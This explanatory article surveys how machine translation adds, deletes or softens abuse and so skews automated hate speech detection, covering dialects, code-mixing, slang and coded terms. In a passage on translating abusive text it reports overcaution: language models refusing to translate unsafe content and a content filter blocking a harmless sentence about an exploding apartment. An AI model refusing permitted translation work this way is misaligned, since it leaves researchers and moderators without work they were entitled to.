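# Translation errors in the detection of hateful content across languages

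## How is hateful content detected across languages, and where does translation come in?

Hateful content detection uses software to find posts that attack or demean people, so that a platform can remove them, hide them or send them to a human moderator. The software learns from examples, and more of these are in English than in any other language. Developers who want to check posts in Urdu, Spanish or Amharic therefore have to apply what a system has learned from English, and machine translation is a common way to do this. A translation can add, remove or soften abuse, which may cause the system to miss an attack or flag an innocent remark.

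### Hate speech, toxicity and the supply of examples

Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a paper on how to define hate speech, treats the link to group membership as the defining feature. Toxicity is the broader class of insulting, obscene or threatening language, whether or not it targets a group. "You are an idiot" is toxic, and adding "like everyone in your religion" makes it hate speech as well. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) describes a well-known toxicity dataset with separate labels for obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit language and identity attacks, of which only the last corresponds to hate speech.

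Some datasets treat "abuse" and "toxicity" as synonyms for hate speech, while others treat them as separate categories, according to *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022). *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) counted 47 different labels across 69 datasets. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets and found 23 that report no definition. Another 34 use a single yes-or-no label, such as hateful or not, or toxic or not.

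Datasets define hateful content differently, which causes problems when a system trained on one dataset is applied to posts from another. Among the datasets used in *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), the Urdu one counts profanity and vulgar insults against individuals, while the Malay one requires an attack on the dignity of a group. A crude insult to one person therefore meets the Urdu definition but not the Malay one, even if the translation is accurate.

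A labelled example is a post paired with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful", usually assigned by a human annotator. A classifier is a program that learns from thousands of these examples which features of a text go with which label. It gives each new post a score, and the platform flags posts that score above a chosen threshold. Some systems add an explanation generator, which gives the moderator a reason for the label. It may mark the words responsible (a rationale) or state in a sentence whom the post attacks and what it implies (a free-text explanation).

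Good labels are hard to produce because annotators need to know the culture as well as the language, and reading the posts can harm them. English has the most labelled datasets. Wang and colleagues count 55 in English among their 135, with Italian and German next at eight each. In *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection*, Jiang and Zubiaga (2024) reviewed 67 papers and found that English made up 26% of the languages in the 82 datasets those papers used, ahead of Hindi at 9%. The English share is probably lower there because researchers doing cross-lingual work seek out other languages. English datasets can also be much larger. The English collection that Bokaei and colleagues drew on has 360,494 posts, while the Malay one has 5,014.

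A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models. It is unclear whether the gap between these languages and English is closing. An earlier review by Tonneau and colleagues reported that English was becoming less dominant, but Wang and colleagues found its share stable and suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement.

### Three ways to reach another language

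Suppose a platform has labelled examples in English and needs to check posts in Spanish. English is then the data language, the language of the labelled examples, and Spanish is the target language, the language of the posts. Meaning can be lost at four points: in the translation, in the label carried over from the original, in the model trained on the result, and in the explanation a moderator reads.

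An invented Spanish post reads, "Los del norte no dan un palo al agua." It literally says that northerners do not strike the water with a stick, but the idiom means that they never do any work. In this hypothetical case, the platform's rules cover insults against people from a region, so the right verdict is to flag the post. The English examples include a similar remark, "Northerners are bone idle", labelled "hateful".

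Training on translated data ("translate-train" in the literature) means translating the English examples into Spanish before any Spanish post arrives. A machine translates "Northerners are bone idle", and the developers attach the English label to the result. If the result is "Los norteños son huesos inactivos" (northerners are inactive bones), the training set now contains a nonsensical sentence marked as hateful, a label that fit only the English original. The classifier trains on thousands of translated examples, good and bad, and may pick up the unnatural wording typical of translated text (translationese) along with the abuse. The platform then feeds in the real post in its original Spanish, undamaged by translation. But English examples will seldom produce the phrase "no dan un palo al agua", so the classifier may have had little chance to learn it.

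Translating before checking ("translate-test") is the reverse approach. The developers train the classifier on the original English examples, and the machine translates each incoming Spanish post into English. A good translation gives "Northerners never do a stroke of work", which is close enough to "bone idle" that the classifier may well flag it. A literal one gives "Those from the north don't hit the water with a stick", which gets a low score, so the post passes. Any explanation is based on the same English sentence, so a moderator who asks for one might read that the post describes how northerners behave near water, and cannot tell that anything is missing without knowing Spanish.

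Developers translate content into English because many models handle English best. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which used the small language model Llama2-7B, gives this reason but acknowledges that translation adds noise and loses some linguistic features.

Direct transfer ("zero-shot cross-lingual transfer") has no translation step. It starts from a multilingual model, which has already trained on unlabelled text in many languages and represents words of similar meaning, such as English "cat" and German "Katze", by similar numbers. Developers train this model on the English labelled examples and apply it to the Spanish post as written. They hope the model represents "no dan un palo al agua" similarly to "bone idle", but it may not, particularly if its training text contained little colloquial Spanish. Meaning can be lost here, as it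 can in translation, but there is no faulty translation to inspect.

The difference can be written in symbols, where *x* is an English example, *y* is its label, *p* is the Spanish post and *f* is the trained classifier.

- Training on translated data learns *f* from pairs (*T*(*x*), *y*), where *T* translates English into Spanish, and then computes *f*(*p*).
- Translating before checking learns *f* from pairs (*x*, *y*) and computes *f*(*S*(*p*)), where *S* translates Spanish into English.
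- Direct transfer learns *f* from pairs (*x*, *y*) and computes *f*(*p*).

A single translation error in *T* spoils one training example among thousands and may hardly matter unless it recurs, but an error in *S* can determine whether the post being checked is classified as hateful.

### How researchers score a classifier

A false positive is a harmless post the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post it misses. The counts below come from an invented test of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful.

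| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 60 | 40 (false negatives) |
| Harmless posts | 30 (false positives) | 870 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 out of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.63, and it falls sharply if either one is low. Accuracy is much higher, at 93%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

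Jiang and Zubiaga found that papers in this field most often report macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. For the table above, macro F1 is a respectable 0.80, even though the detector misses four in ten hateful posts.

AUC does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Authors often multiply F1 and AUC by 100.

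Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that this trade-off was severe in all the languages it examined, and that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of the hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. The false positives were mainly offensive posts that target no protected group. This confusion of toxicity with hate speech can arise without any translation.

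Translation can distort a classifier's test score as well as its decisions, because researchers sometimes build a test in one language by translating a test from another. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, call this the translation fidelity problem. They warn that sarcasm, coded speech and slurs may become benign in translation and inflate the results. Scores could also fall if a translated sentence loses its abuse but keeps the label "hateful", because a classifier that reasonably treats it as harmless would be marked wrong.

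### The state of the field

Jiang and Zubiaga, whose literature search ended in July 2023, report that multilingual models quickly replaced translation as the dominant approach. They class 25 of the 67 papers they reviewed as direct transfer, though they use the term broadly and include some work that adds translated text. For machine translation, they cite five papers that translate out of the target language, three that translate into it and five that do both. English is the most common data language, and the most common target languages are Spanish, German and Italian. The evidence is therefore most plentiful for languages that resemble English, and how well a method works for German may not predict how well it works for Amharic.

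Detection systems still use translation, however. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity argue that developers have to rely on it because data in low-resource languages is scarce, and that translation errors compound the systems' other weaknesses. Jiang and Zubiaga are somewhat more favourable. They accept that translation can weaken a text's toxicity, but still consider translated text a useful supplementary input.

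Direct transfer can also reduce detection performance. Bokaei and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA-3-8B separately on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Versions tested on the language they were trained on reached macro F1 scores between 75 and 96. The version trained on English scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for the versions trained on those languages. No translation took place, so mistranslation cannot explain the drop. Part of it may come from differences in the datasets' topics and definitions, which the experiment could not fully separate from differences in language.

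Large language models, general-purpose systems that follow written instructions, have since made a simpler method common. The developer gives the model the post in its original language and asks whether it is hateful, without providing labelled examples or translating the post first. Platforms are moving towards such models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to use them for more than 90% of its review work for certain content formats by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

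The models read some languages much better than others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82 on English, 75 on Spanish and 45 on Urdu when Bokaei and colleagues tested it without further training. Random guessing would score close to 50 on their Urdu test. The Urdu posts were written in Latin letters, which may have made them harder. Newer models do better. Google's small Gemma-4 beat its predecessor, Gemma-3, in all 14 languages, though it still scored only 50 on Urdu.

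*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tested a model with English instructions and posts in other languages. Its performance was nearly perfect on harmless posts but notably poor on slurs, which differ from language to language. On a related task, rewriting toxic posts in neutral words, the model often translated the posts into English without being asked, so translation can happen even when a system has no translation step.

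## How does machine translation change an abusive message?

Once a post has been translated, whether as a planned step or because a language model translated it unasked, the verdict depends on the translated wording. Most translation errors matter little here, since an insult with the wrong article is still recognisably an insult. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, concentrate on critical errors, which change the meaning so drastically that they could mislead or harm someone. One of their seven categories, toxicity deviation, covers errors that add abuse, delete it, change it into other words or leave it untranslated.

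A translation as abusive as the original contains no toxicity deviation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced Meta's translation system for 200 languages, likewise holds that a translator should render toxic text faithfully and add no toxicity.

### The four forms

The first two rows below come from *Critical error categories and examples*, in which Specia gives annotators short examples of these errors. The other two come from Arabic translations in Al Sharou and Specia's study. The third column shows each faulty translation translated back into English.

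| Form | Original | Translation | Likely error if a classifier checks the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse added | "You're a band of brothers" | "You're a band of bastards" | False positive |
| Abuse deleted | "Stop editing my page! leave it fucking alone!" | "Stop editing my page!" | False negative |
| Abuse changed | "Homo", as a slur | "human" | Usually a false negative |
| Abuse untranslated | "#asshole" | The same English word in an Arabic sentence | Usually a false negative |

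Machine translation can add abuse by mistranslating a word, as with "brothers", or by inventing text. In another of Specia's examples, the translation adds a second question, "Not enough sex?", after "What is the problem?" Researchers call such invention hallucination. Added abuse produces a false positive only if the original post was harmless, because it doesn't change the verdict on a post that was already hateful.

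The effect of changed abuse is harder to predict. The new words may be just as harsh, in which case the classifier may still flag the post, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Often the translation is milder than the original, a toxicity deviation called softening, which tends to cause false negatives. A change can also remove the target. If "human" replaces the slur, a hateful message becomes merely rude, and little remains for a classifier to detect as an attack on a group. Untranslated abuse may be easier to recover, since a classifier built on a multilingual model could recognise a foreign insult that was not in an English-only classifier's training data.

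The translation of a single post can contain several of these errors. Al Sharou and Specia ran a comment through three systems to translate it into Arabic. The comment begins "Piss off Homo, no one wants to hear from you", taunts its target about being unable to marry, and ends with the insult in the last row of the table. Google Translate rendered "piss off" as "rape", wrote "Homo" in Arabic letters, and dropped both the marriage taunt and the final insult. Bing rendered "piss off" as "urinate", kept the taunt, and left the final insult in English. Systran turned the slur into "human" but also kept the taunt. A classifier might well flag Google's version, but for sexual violence that isn't in the original comment.

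The comment was one of 100 English sentences from Wikipedia discussions that Al Sharou and Specia machine-translated into Chinese, Italian and Arabic. Three professional translators per language recorded the type of the first critical error they found in each sentence. On average, they marked a toxicity deviation in 16 of the Chinese translations, 24 of the Italian and 39 of the Arabic. No other type of critical error was nearly as common. But the researchers picked half of the sentences for features that are hard to translate, including offensive language, so the counts do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary posts.

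The translators mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained a critical error. Average agreement was between 0.71 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the type of error (0.42 to 0.62), and two of the Chinese annotators may have worked together despite instructions not to. Some annotators also read only the translation when it sounded fluent, which is all a moderator who does not know the original language can do.

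The choice of translation system can change how a language model labels a post. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, translated 125 posts from Urdu datasets into English with both Google's service and a small version of Meta's system. Three language models then labelled each translation as hateful, offensive or normal. The two translations of a post received the same label in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the models, which this comparison does not measure separately.

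### Why translators mishandle abuse

Translation systems learn largely from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), and much of it is formal. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on translating 1,600 languages, observes that large multilingual collections contain too much formal and religious writing and too little colloquial language. Insults are therefore scarce, so Al Sharou and Specia expected offensive sentences to cause critical errors. In their Arabic data, most translations with critical errors did come from offensive sentences.

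Machine translation seldom leaves a visible gap where a word is unfamiliar to the system. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan, 2024) examined Arabic tweets about depression, which pose a similar detection problem. The researchers translated the tweets with Google Translate and ran an English classifier on the results. Where the classifier missed a sign of distress, a bilingual annotator checked whether the translation had caused the error. Only 7% of the roughly 800 critical errors were deletions. The system more often replaced the unknown word with a wrong phrase, and the researchers suspect that it chooses whatever is most probable in the context. A two-word tweet meaning "I have anxiety" became "I feel tight", which is grammatical and gives an English reader no reason for concern. An unfamiliar insult could be mistranslated in the same way,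 although the study doesn't show how often this happens.

Human translators may also contribute to the softening of abusive messages. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) examines how people translate informal online text for the datasets that researchers use to evaluate translation systems. Some translators omit non-standard wording, and some replace profanity with less offensive terms. If the reference translation softens an insult, a system that keeps its full force may score lower for accuracy.

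Even a system trained on plenty of vulgar text would face words with no exact counterpart. A slur has both a literal meaning and a degree of offensiveness, which depends on who uses it and against whom. The nearest English word may match only one of these, so the translator has to choose. Idioms cause a related problem. Bing's "urinate" is a reasonable translation of "piss" but not of "piss off". Abuse that contains no offensive word is even harder to translate, and *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) says that translation may lose such implicit toxicity.

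Large language models were trained on far more informal text than older translation systems, which should help them translate abusive messages. However, developers also train them to decline requests for harmful content, and a request to translate a slur looks much like a request to write one. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that language models often refuse to translate unsafe content, while Google's conventional translation service typically does not. The team needed unsafe examples for about 5% of its training data, so it identified them with a safety classifier and used Google's service to translate them all.

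Refusals to translate can be hard to predict. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2, on a standard set of translation sentences. Both returned no translation for a few that touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. One sentence with no abusive content, "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded", was translated into Polish, but a request to translate it into Czech triggered the content filter.

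Developers can try to prevent softened translations with instructions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues told five language models to preserve a post's tone and intensity and not to "soften or sanitise" it. The models refused only 29 times in nearly 23,000 translations, and 23 of those refusals came from GPT-4o. Developers can also use a model fine-tuned for translation, which refuses less often according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025). A low refusal rate is only partly reassuring, because a system can detect a refusal and send the post to a person, but a sanitised translation looks like any other. Kara-Isitt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate translation quality from the classifier's consistency, so it does not show whether the models obeyed the instruction.

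### Evidence of softening

The largest test of softening here used comments on Brazilian news sites. Kobellarz and Silva (2022), in *Should We Translate?*, collected 128,898 Portuguese comments from the period of the 2018 presidential election and translated them into English with Microsoft's service. After removing very short and garbled comments, they scored about 96,000 in each language with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Translation lowered the overall scores, mainly because comments that scored very high in Portuguese scored lower in English. These are the comments a platform would most want to catch. Kobellarz and Silva recommend scoring the original where possible. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites their finding as its reason for leaving Portuguese posts untranslated.

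The translator may not have caused the whole drop. Perspective can treat Portuguese and English differently, so two equally toxic comments might get different scores. In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues ran Perspective on Wikipedia discussion comments in five languages and on Google's English translations of them. The comments also had human labels, which makes it possible to see how much this difference could matter. Perspective classified the original and the translation the same way for 84% to 87% of the French, Italian and Spanish comments and 82% of the Russian ones, but only 61% of the Portuguese ones.

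Perspective's rating changed from toxic to non-toxic for 38.4% of all Portuguese comments after translation into English. Many of these changes probably corrected false alarms rather than reflecting softened abuse. Perspective's precision on the untranslated Portuguese was 0.34 against the human labels, so about two-thirds of the comments it flagged were harmless.

The Russian result is the opposite and has a similar weakness. Of 3,296 comments that Perspective rated non-toxic in Russian, it rated 636 toxic in English translation, and Roy and colleagues warn that translation may expose readers to abuse that was not in the original. But Perspective had found only 38% of the toxic Russian comments. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 750 of the 3,296 were toxic according to the human labels. So translation may have made existing abuse easier to detect rather than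 adding it.

A change in score is therefore weak evidence of a change in meaning unless someone compares the two texts. This does not overturn Kobellarz and Silva's finding, which comes from different comments and a different translator. They also judged Perspective's performance on Portuguese acceptable.

### English, Spanish and Urdu tweets

Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, compared originals with translations. They gathered 10,193 tweets (3,834 in English, 3,197 in Urdu and 3,162 in Spanish), and native speakers labelled each one "hateful" or "not hateful". The guidelines counted all insults and abusive language as hateful, so the study is about toxicity more than hate speech. The researchers used Google Translate to build a combined dataset in each language from its own tweets and translations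 of the other two sets. They then compared a range of classifiers. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on English and Spanish, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85, and Qwen 2.5 72B did best on Urdu, with 0.81.

Machine translation can soften an abusive message, and Usman and colleagues report that this led to false negatives. "¡Qué mierda de gente!", roughly "What shitty people!", became "What bad people!" "Hijo de puta" (son of a bitch) became "jerk", as did a strong Urdu insult. "Pendejo", a Latin American insult, became "fool". Each translation still shows that the writer dislikes someone but loses much of the hostility. The pipeline included a manual check of slang translations, which evidently missed some errors.

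One study attributes about 20% of 126 misclassified Spanish tweets, or around 25, to ambiguities in translation. There are several reasons not to rely on this figure, although hardly anyone else has tried to count such errors.

First, the study's error counts are inconsistent. Its results table for Spanish lists 119 false positives and 187 false negatives, or 306 errors, and it is unclear how the 126 relate to these. If there were 306 errors, the same 25 tweets would account for only 8% of them. The study also describes 61 Spanish errors involving slang or idiom as about 3% of GPT-3.5's misclassifications, but 61 is 3% of all 2,039 tweets in the test. Likewise, it presents 102 and 143 English errors as 5% and 7% of misclassifications, but these are percentages of all test tweets.

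It is also unclear which text the classifier was given. The test set for each language contains 2,039 tweets, a fifth of the whole collection, whereas a fifth of the Spanish tweets would be only 632. The "Spanish" test set therefore seems to include tweets translated from English and Urdu. The pipeline leaves Spanish tweets in Spanish when it builds the Spanish collection, so it is not obvious how a bad English translation could have affected how they were classified.

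The F1 scores are doubtful too. Usman and colleagues write that they trained the language models on the entire dataset, which would include the test tweets, but elsewhere they describe the same models as learning from only a few examples. If the models were trained on the test tweets, their scores on new tweets would probably be lower. Finally, nobody reran the misclassified tweets with a better translation, so we can't tell whether the bad translations caused the misclassifications. The study is good evidence that Google Translate softened particular insults, but its evidence of how many errors this causes is weak.

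### How often does translation add abuse?

Researchers have measured added toxicity, meaning abuse in the translation that was not in the original, on a much larger scale than softening. It is easier to study because researchers can start with harmless sentences, so any toxicity in the translation must be an error.

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), an early large study, used Meta's 200-language system to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", were built from templates that combine nouns with nearly 600 descriptions of people. A translation counted as toxic if it contained a word from a list of toxic terms in that language. The rate ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13. The maximum was 5% partly because the researchers removed languages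 with higher rates, judging their word lists faulty.

The results included both mistranslated and hallucinated abuse. The system mistranslated "gangly" into Catalan as "malparit" (bastard), and it added a vulgar French word for female genitals to the sentence "I love being chubby". To separate the two causes, Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each translated word drew on the original sentence rather than on the words the system had already produced. They treated a share below 40% as a sign of hallucination. About 46% of the toxic words were above that threshold, which suggests mistranslation. However, only 55% of the non-toxic words were above it, so the test distinguishes the causes only loosely.

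Added toxicity was most common in translations of nonsense words (3.0%), followed by descriptions of sexual orientation (1.5%) and of gender and sex (0.7%). If the same pattern holds in real posts, people who mention being gay would be more likely than others to have a harmless remark flagged. Across languages, general translation quality had almost no correlation with added toxicity (−0.06).

The more recent measurements by Alastruey and colleagues cover 207 languages and four translation models. In place of word lists they used a classifier that gives each sentence a raw toxicity score, *z*. Because the classifier scores some languages higher than others, they subtracted *μ*, the average score for clean sentences in the same language:

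Added toxicity = (*z* of translation − *μ* of its language) − (*z* of original − *μ* of its language)

They flagged a translation if this difference exceeded a threshold and the classifier also put the probability of toxicity above 20%.

| Model | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (Meta's earlier system) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
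| OMT-NLLB (Meta, 2026) | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA (Meta, 2026) | 0.52% | 0.06% |

These rates are very low, and some of the flags are probably false alarms. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of clean sentence pairs would exceed it by chance before the probability condition was applied. They also tested the classifier on only 30 languages, where its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

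The earlier system in the table appears to be the one that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested. On their sentences it added toxicity in up to 5% of translations from English, depending on the language, while on the newer sentences the average was 0.07%. Most of this difference must come from the sentences, the languages included and the method of detection, so it doesn't show that translators improved greatly between 2022 and 2026. Alastruey and colleagues used professionally written, non-toxic sentences and accept that these may be poor at provoking added toxicity.

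They nevertheless suggest that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts", which is more than the test can show. The test uses harmless sentences, so it estimates only how often translation makes a harmless original toxic. A moderator who translates posts before checking them also needs to know how often translation makes a toxic original harmless. The two rates are calculated from different sets of posts, and one can be low while the other is high. For example, a translator that deleted every insult would get a perfect score on this test but would be useless for moderation.

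The 2022 study has the same gap, since Costa-jussà and colleagues explicitly exclude deletion. Some of their templates express hatred, such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group. But no English sentence in the collection contained a word from the toxic list, so the method counted these as clean and would not have detected a translation that made them friendlier.

Suppose a platform translates 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. If translation adds abuse to 1% of the 900 harmless posts, 9 people risk being falsely accused. If it also softens a fifth of the hateful posts so much that the classifier misses them, 20 hateful posts stay up. The 1% is in line with the highest rate in the table above, but the one-fifth is invented, because none of these studies gives a reliable rate for lost abuse. To measure that rate, bilingual readers would have to compare a large sample of abusive posts with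 their translations. Al Sharou and Specia did this for 100 sentences but counted all four forms of toxicity deviation together.

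## Why do dialect, slang and coded terms make translation errors worse?

People rarely insult each other in the formal language that translation systems mostly learn from. They write in dialect, mix languages in one sentence, and use slang or coded terms that many native speakers would not understand. Researchers have mostly studied how machines translate such language in ordinary sentences rather than hateful ones, so they know more about how the errors arise than about how much abuse goes undetected because of them.

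### Dialect words with a standard double

Arabic speakers read the news in Modern Standard Arabic but talk, and often post, in a regional dialect. Some words look the same in both but mean different things. For example, the letters that spell "socks" in one dialect spell "drink" in the standard language. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) report in *LQM* that a language model translated a phrase about two pairs of women's socks as "Two girly yellow and red drinks".

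Magdy and colleagues tested six language models on television dialogue in seven dialects, and linguists marked the errors. When the models translated into English, 6.67% of the errors came from giving a dialect word its standard meaning, and another 9.33% came from not recognising a dialect word. For example, a model did not recognise an Egyptian word for "unemployed", which the speaker used to address a group, and translated it as "you crazy ones". This turned a jibe about joblessness into one about mental health, which could lead a moderator to apply the wrong rule.

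The linguists also graded how serious each error was. A minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, and the score of a translation is:

100 × (1 − total points ÷ number of words), with a minimum of 0

A single critical error reduces the score of any sentence of up to 25 words to zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, averaged 79 when translating Palestinian Arabic into English but only 64 for Mauritanian Arabic.

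Detection suffers most when the unfamiliar word names the target. The annotation guidelines in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, include the sentence "Most women think superficially" in three dialects. The word for "women" is *harim* in the Saudi version, *sittat* in the Egyptian and *ayalat* in the Moroccan. If a system mistranslated this word, the classifier could receive a complaint about superficial thinking that names no group.

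Some of the difficulty would remain without translation. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts in six varieties of Arabic and found a substantial gap in performance between the varieties with plenty of training data and the North African dialects.

### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Before a platform can translate a post, it has to identify the language, usually with a language identification program. Code-mixing (using two or more languages in one message) can confuse these programs. According to *MixLID* (2026), common tests of them are designed for inputs in a single language, whereas mixed text needs a label for each word. Even unmixed text can be ambiguous. In *BARRAC* (2026), a classifier labelled a North African Arabic sentence meaning "I said it before and I repeat it" as Modern Standard Arabic, because the two varieties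 overlap.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build moderation or language tools, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi (North African) Arabic or Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. Some worked at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Interviewees said tools for collecting posts often labelled romanised text (text in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script) as English. Tamil specialists said language identification tools often could not tell Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English, from mixtures of English with Kannada or Telugu. Those who worked on Maghrebi Arabic said the tools confused Arabic with Farsi and Urdu, which use similar scripts.

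One Tamil example from the interviews is "Nāyai seruppāla aṭikkaṇum", or "beat the dog with sandals". Suppose someone posts this about a neighbour in Latin letters and adds a few English words. If the language-identification program labels the post as English, the platform skips translation, and an English-only classifier receives a string of unknown words. If the program labels it as Kannada, a Kannada translator may turn the sentence into something fluent and harmless. Either mistake is likely to produce a false negative.

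The interviews show that practitioners run into these problems, but not how often. Shahid and colleagues recruited partly through referrals and did not test the tools. Measurements from other tasks support the general complaint about mixed and romanised text. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that language models lose accuracy sharply on romanised mixtures of English and Indian languages. Models built for Indian languages do better in native scripts but still fail on romanised text.

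*PolyRoute* (2026), which tests routing decisions rather than hate speech detection, found that a multilingual model was right on 79.5% of 156 mixed or romanised inputs. The model did worst on Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and digits), at 73%. Further training raised overall accuracy to 96.2%, so the weakness may be fairly easy to correct where suitable examples exist.

There is less evidence on hate speech itself. *Code-Mixed Telugu-English Hate Speech Detection* (2025) put a mixed Telugu-English dataset through Google Translate and trained the same models on the result. Accuracy generally rose, but F1 fell for several models. The paper's explanation is that some Telugu expressions of hatred have no direct English equivalent. That is plausible, but the same pattern can have other causes, such as a classifier becoming more reluctant to flag anything. *Fine-Tuning Large Language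 Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025) also classified English translations, in this case of mixed Urdu-English text, and lists this as a key limitation.

### Slang that changes faster than the training data

A translation system can learn only the slang in its training text, and some of that slang is out of date by the time developers have collected the text. Kenyan researchers who specialise in Swahili told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate strongly favoured outdated Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English, over newer variants such as Shembeteng. Tanzanian researchers complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over the standard Swahili of Tanzania.

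For some languages, the available text is much older. Quechua specialists criticised technology companies for relying on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are unlikely to contain modern insults. A Quechua linguist said that translation based on grammatical rules worked better than statistical methods, which need data that does not exist. One industry practitioner said their company had used an old Arabic dictionary because it had so little Maghrebi text. These accounts are recollections and opinions, and Google may have updated its service since the interviews.

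*CNeo-Bench* (2026) observes that new Chinese expressions are hard to translate because they are tied to a culture and change quickly. *KoNeoBench* (2026) tests how well language models understand new Korean words, and on one of its tasks the best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 49.96 F1. The test does not measure translation, but a model that does not know what a word means is unlikely to translate it well. According to the same study, showing models how people use a word may help.

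### Coded terms

Some terms have an everyday meaning and a hostile one that only certain readers recognise. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) calls these dog whistles and gives the mild example of "soy", which can imply that a man is liberal and therefore weak and effeminate. Shahid and colleagues heard of two harsher examples. People used the Swahili word "madoadoa" (spots) to spread hatred and incite violence around the Kenyan election of 2007–08, and some people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burka.

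A translator will probably turn "madoadoa" into "spots". This is the dictionary meaning, so it isn't clearly an error, but it removes information that a classifier could have used and can lead to a wrong verdict. A classifier trained on Swahili posts from an election might learn that "madoadoa" is a warning sign. "Spots" is a weaker sign because people also use it for leopards' markings, pimples and parking spaces.

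Coded terms go out of date, as slang does. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that by the 2022 election people had moved on from "madoadoa" and were spreading hatred with words from "Sipangwi", a popular song whose title means "I am not told what to do". A system that had learned the old term would have missed the new ones. The same specialist said researchers could not study the change properly because they had no access to the posts.

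Text processing can also replace an abusive meaning with a harmless one without any translation. Developers often reduce words to their roots before classifying a text. A Tamil specialist told Shahid and colleagues that this step often wrongly reduced a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the root for "sprout", and that the classifier then ignored it.

### Chouxiang, a Chinese internet language

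Chouxiang is a style of writing that emerged on the Chinese internet around 2015, partly to evade censorship. Its users replace parts of a sentence with substitutes that insiders recognise. Much of it is now harmless joking among young people, but some is abusive. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 language models could translate it into Standard Chinese. The test is useful because the original sentences and the translations are both in Chinese, so the models only have to work out what the writer meant.

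The researchers collected 1,099 sentences, each with a human translation and a label of toxic or safe. A machine translation earned 2 points if it kept the full meaning, 1 if it kept the essentials and 0 if it lost them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average, 0.494 when rescaled from 0 to 1, and got 45% of the sentences fully right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.441. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the translations, including its own, but its grades generally agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 150.

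Every model translated the camouflaged toxic sentences worse than the safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that camouflage makes the meaning of abuse harder to recover, and that people may use it to get past moderation. Because the toxic and safe sentences differed in content, the comparison can't show whether the hostility itself made any difference. Whatever the cause, platforms get the worst translations of the posts they most need to understand.

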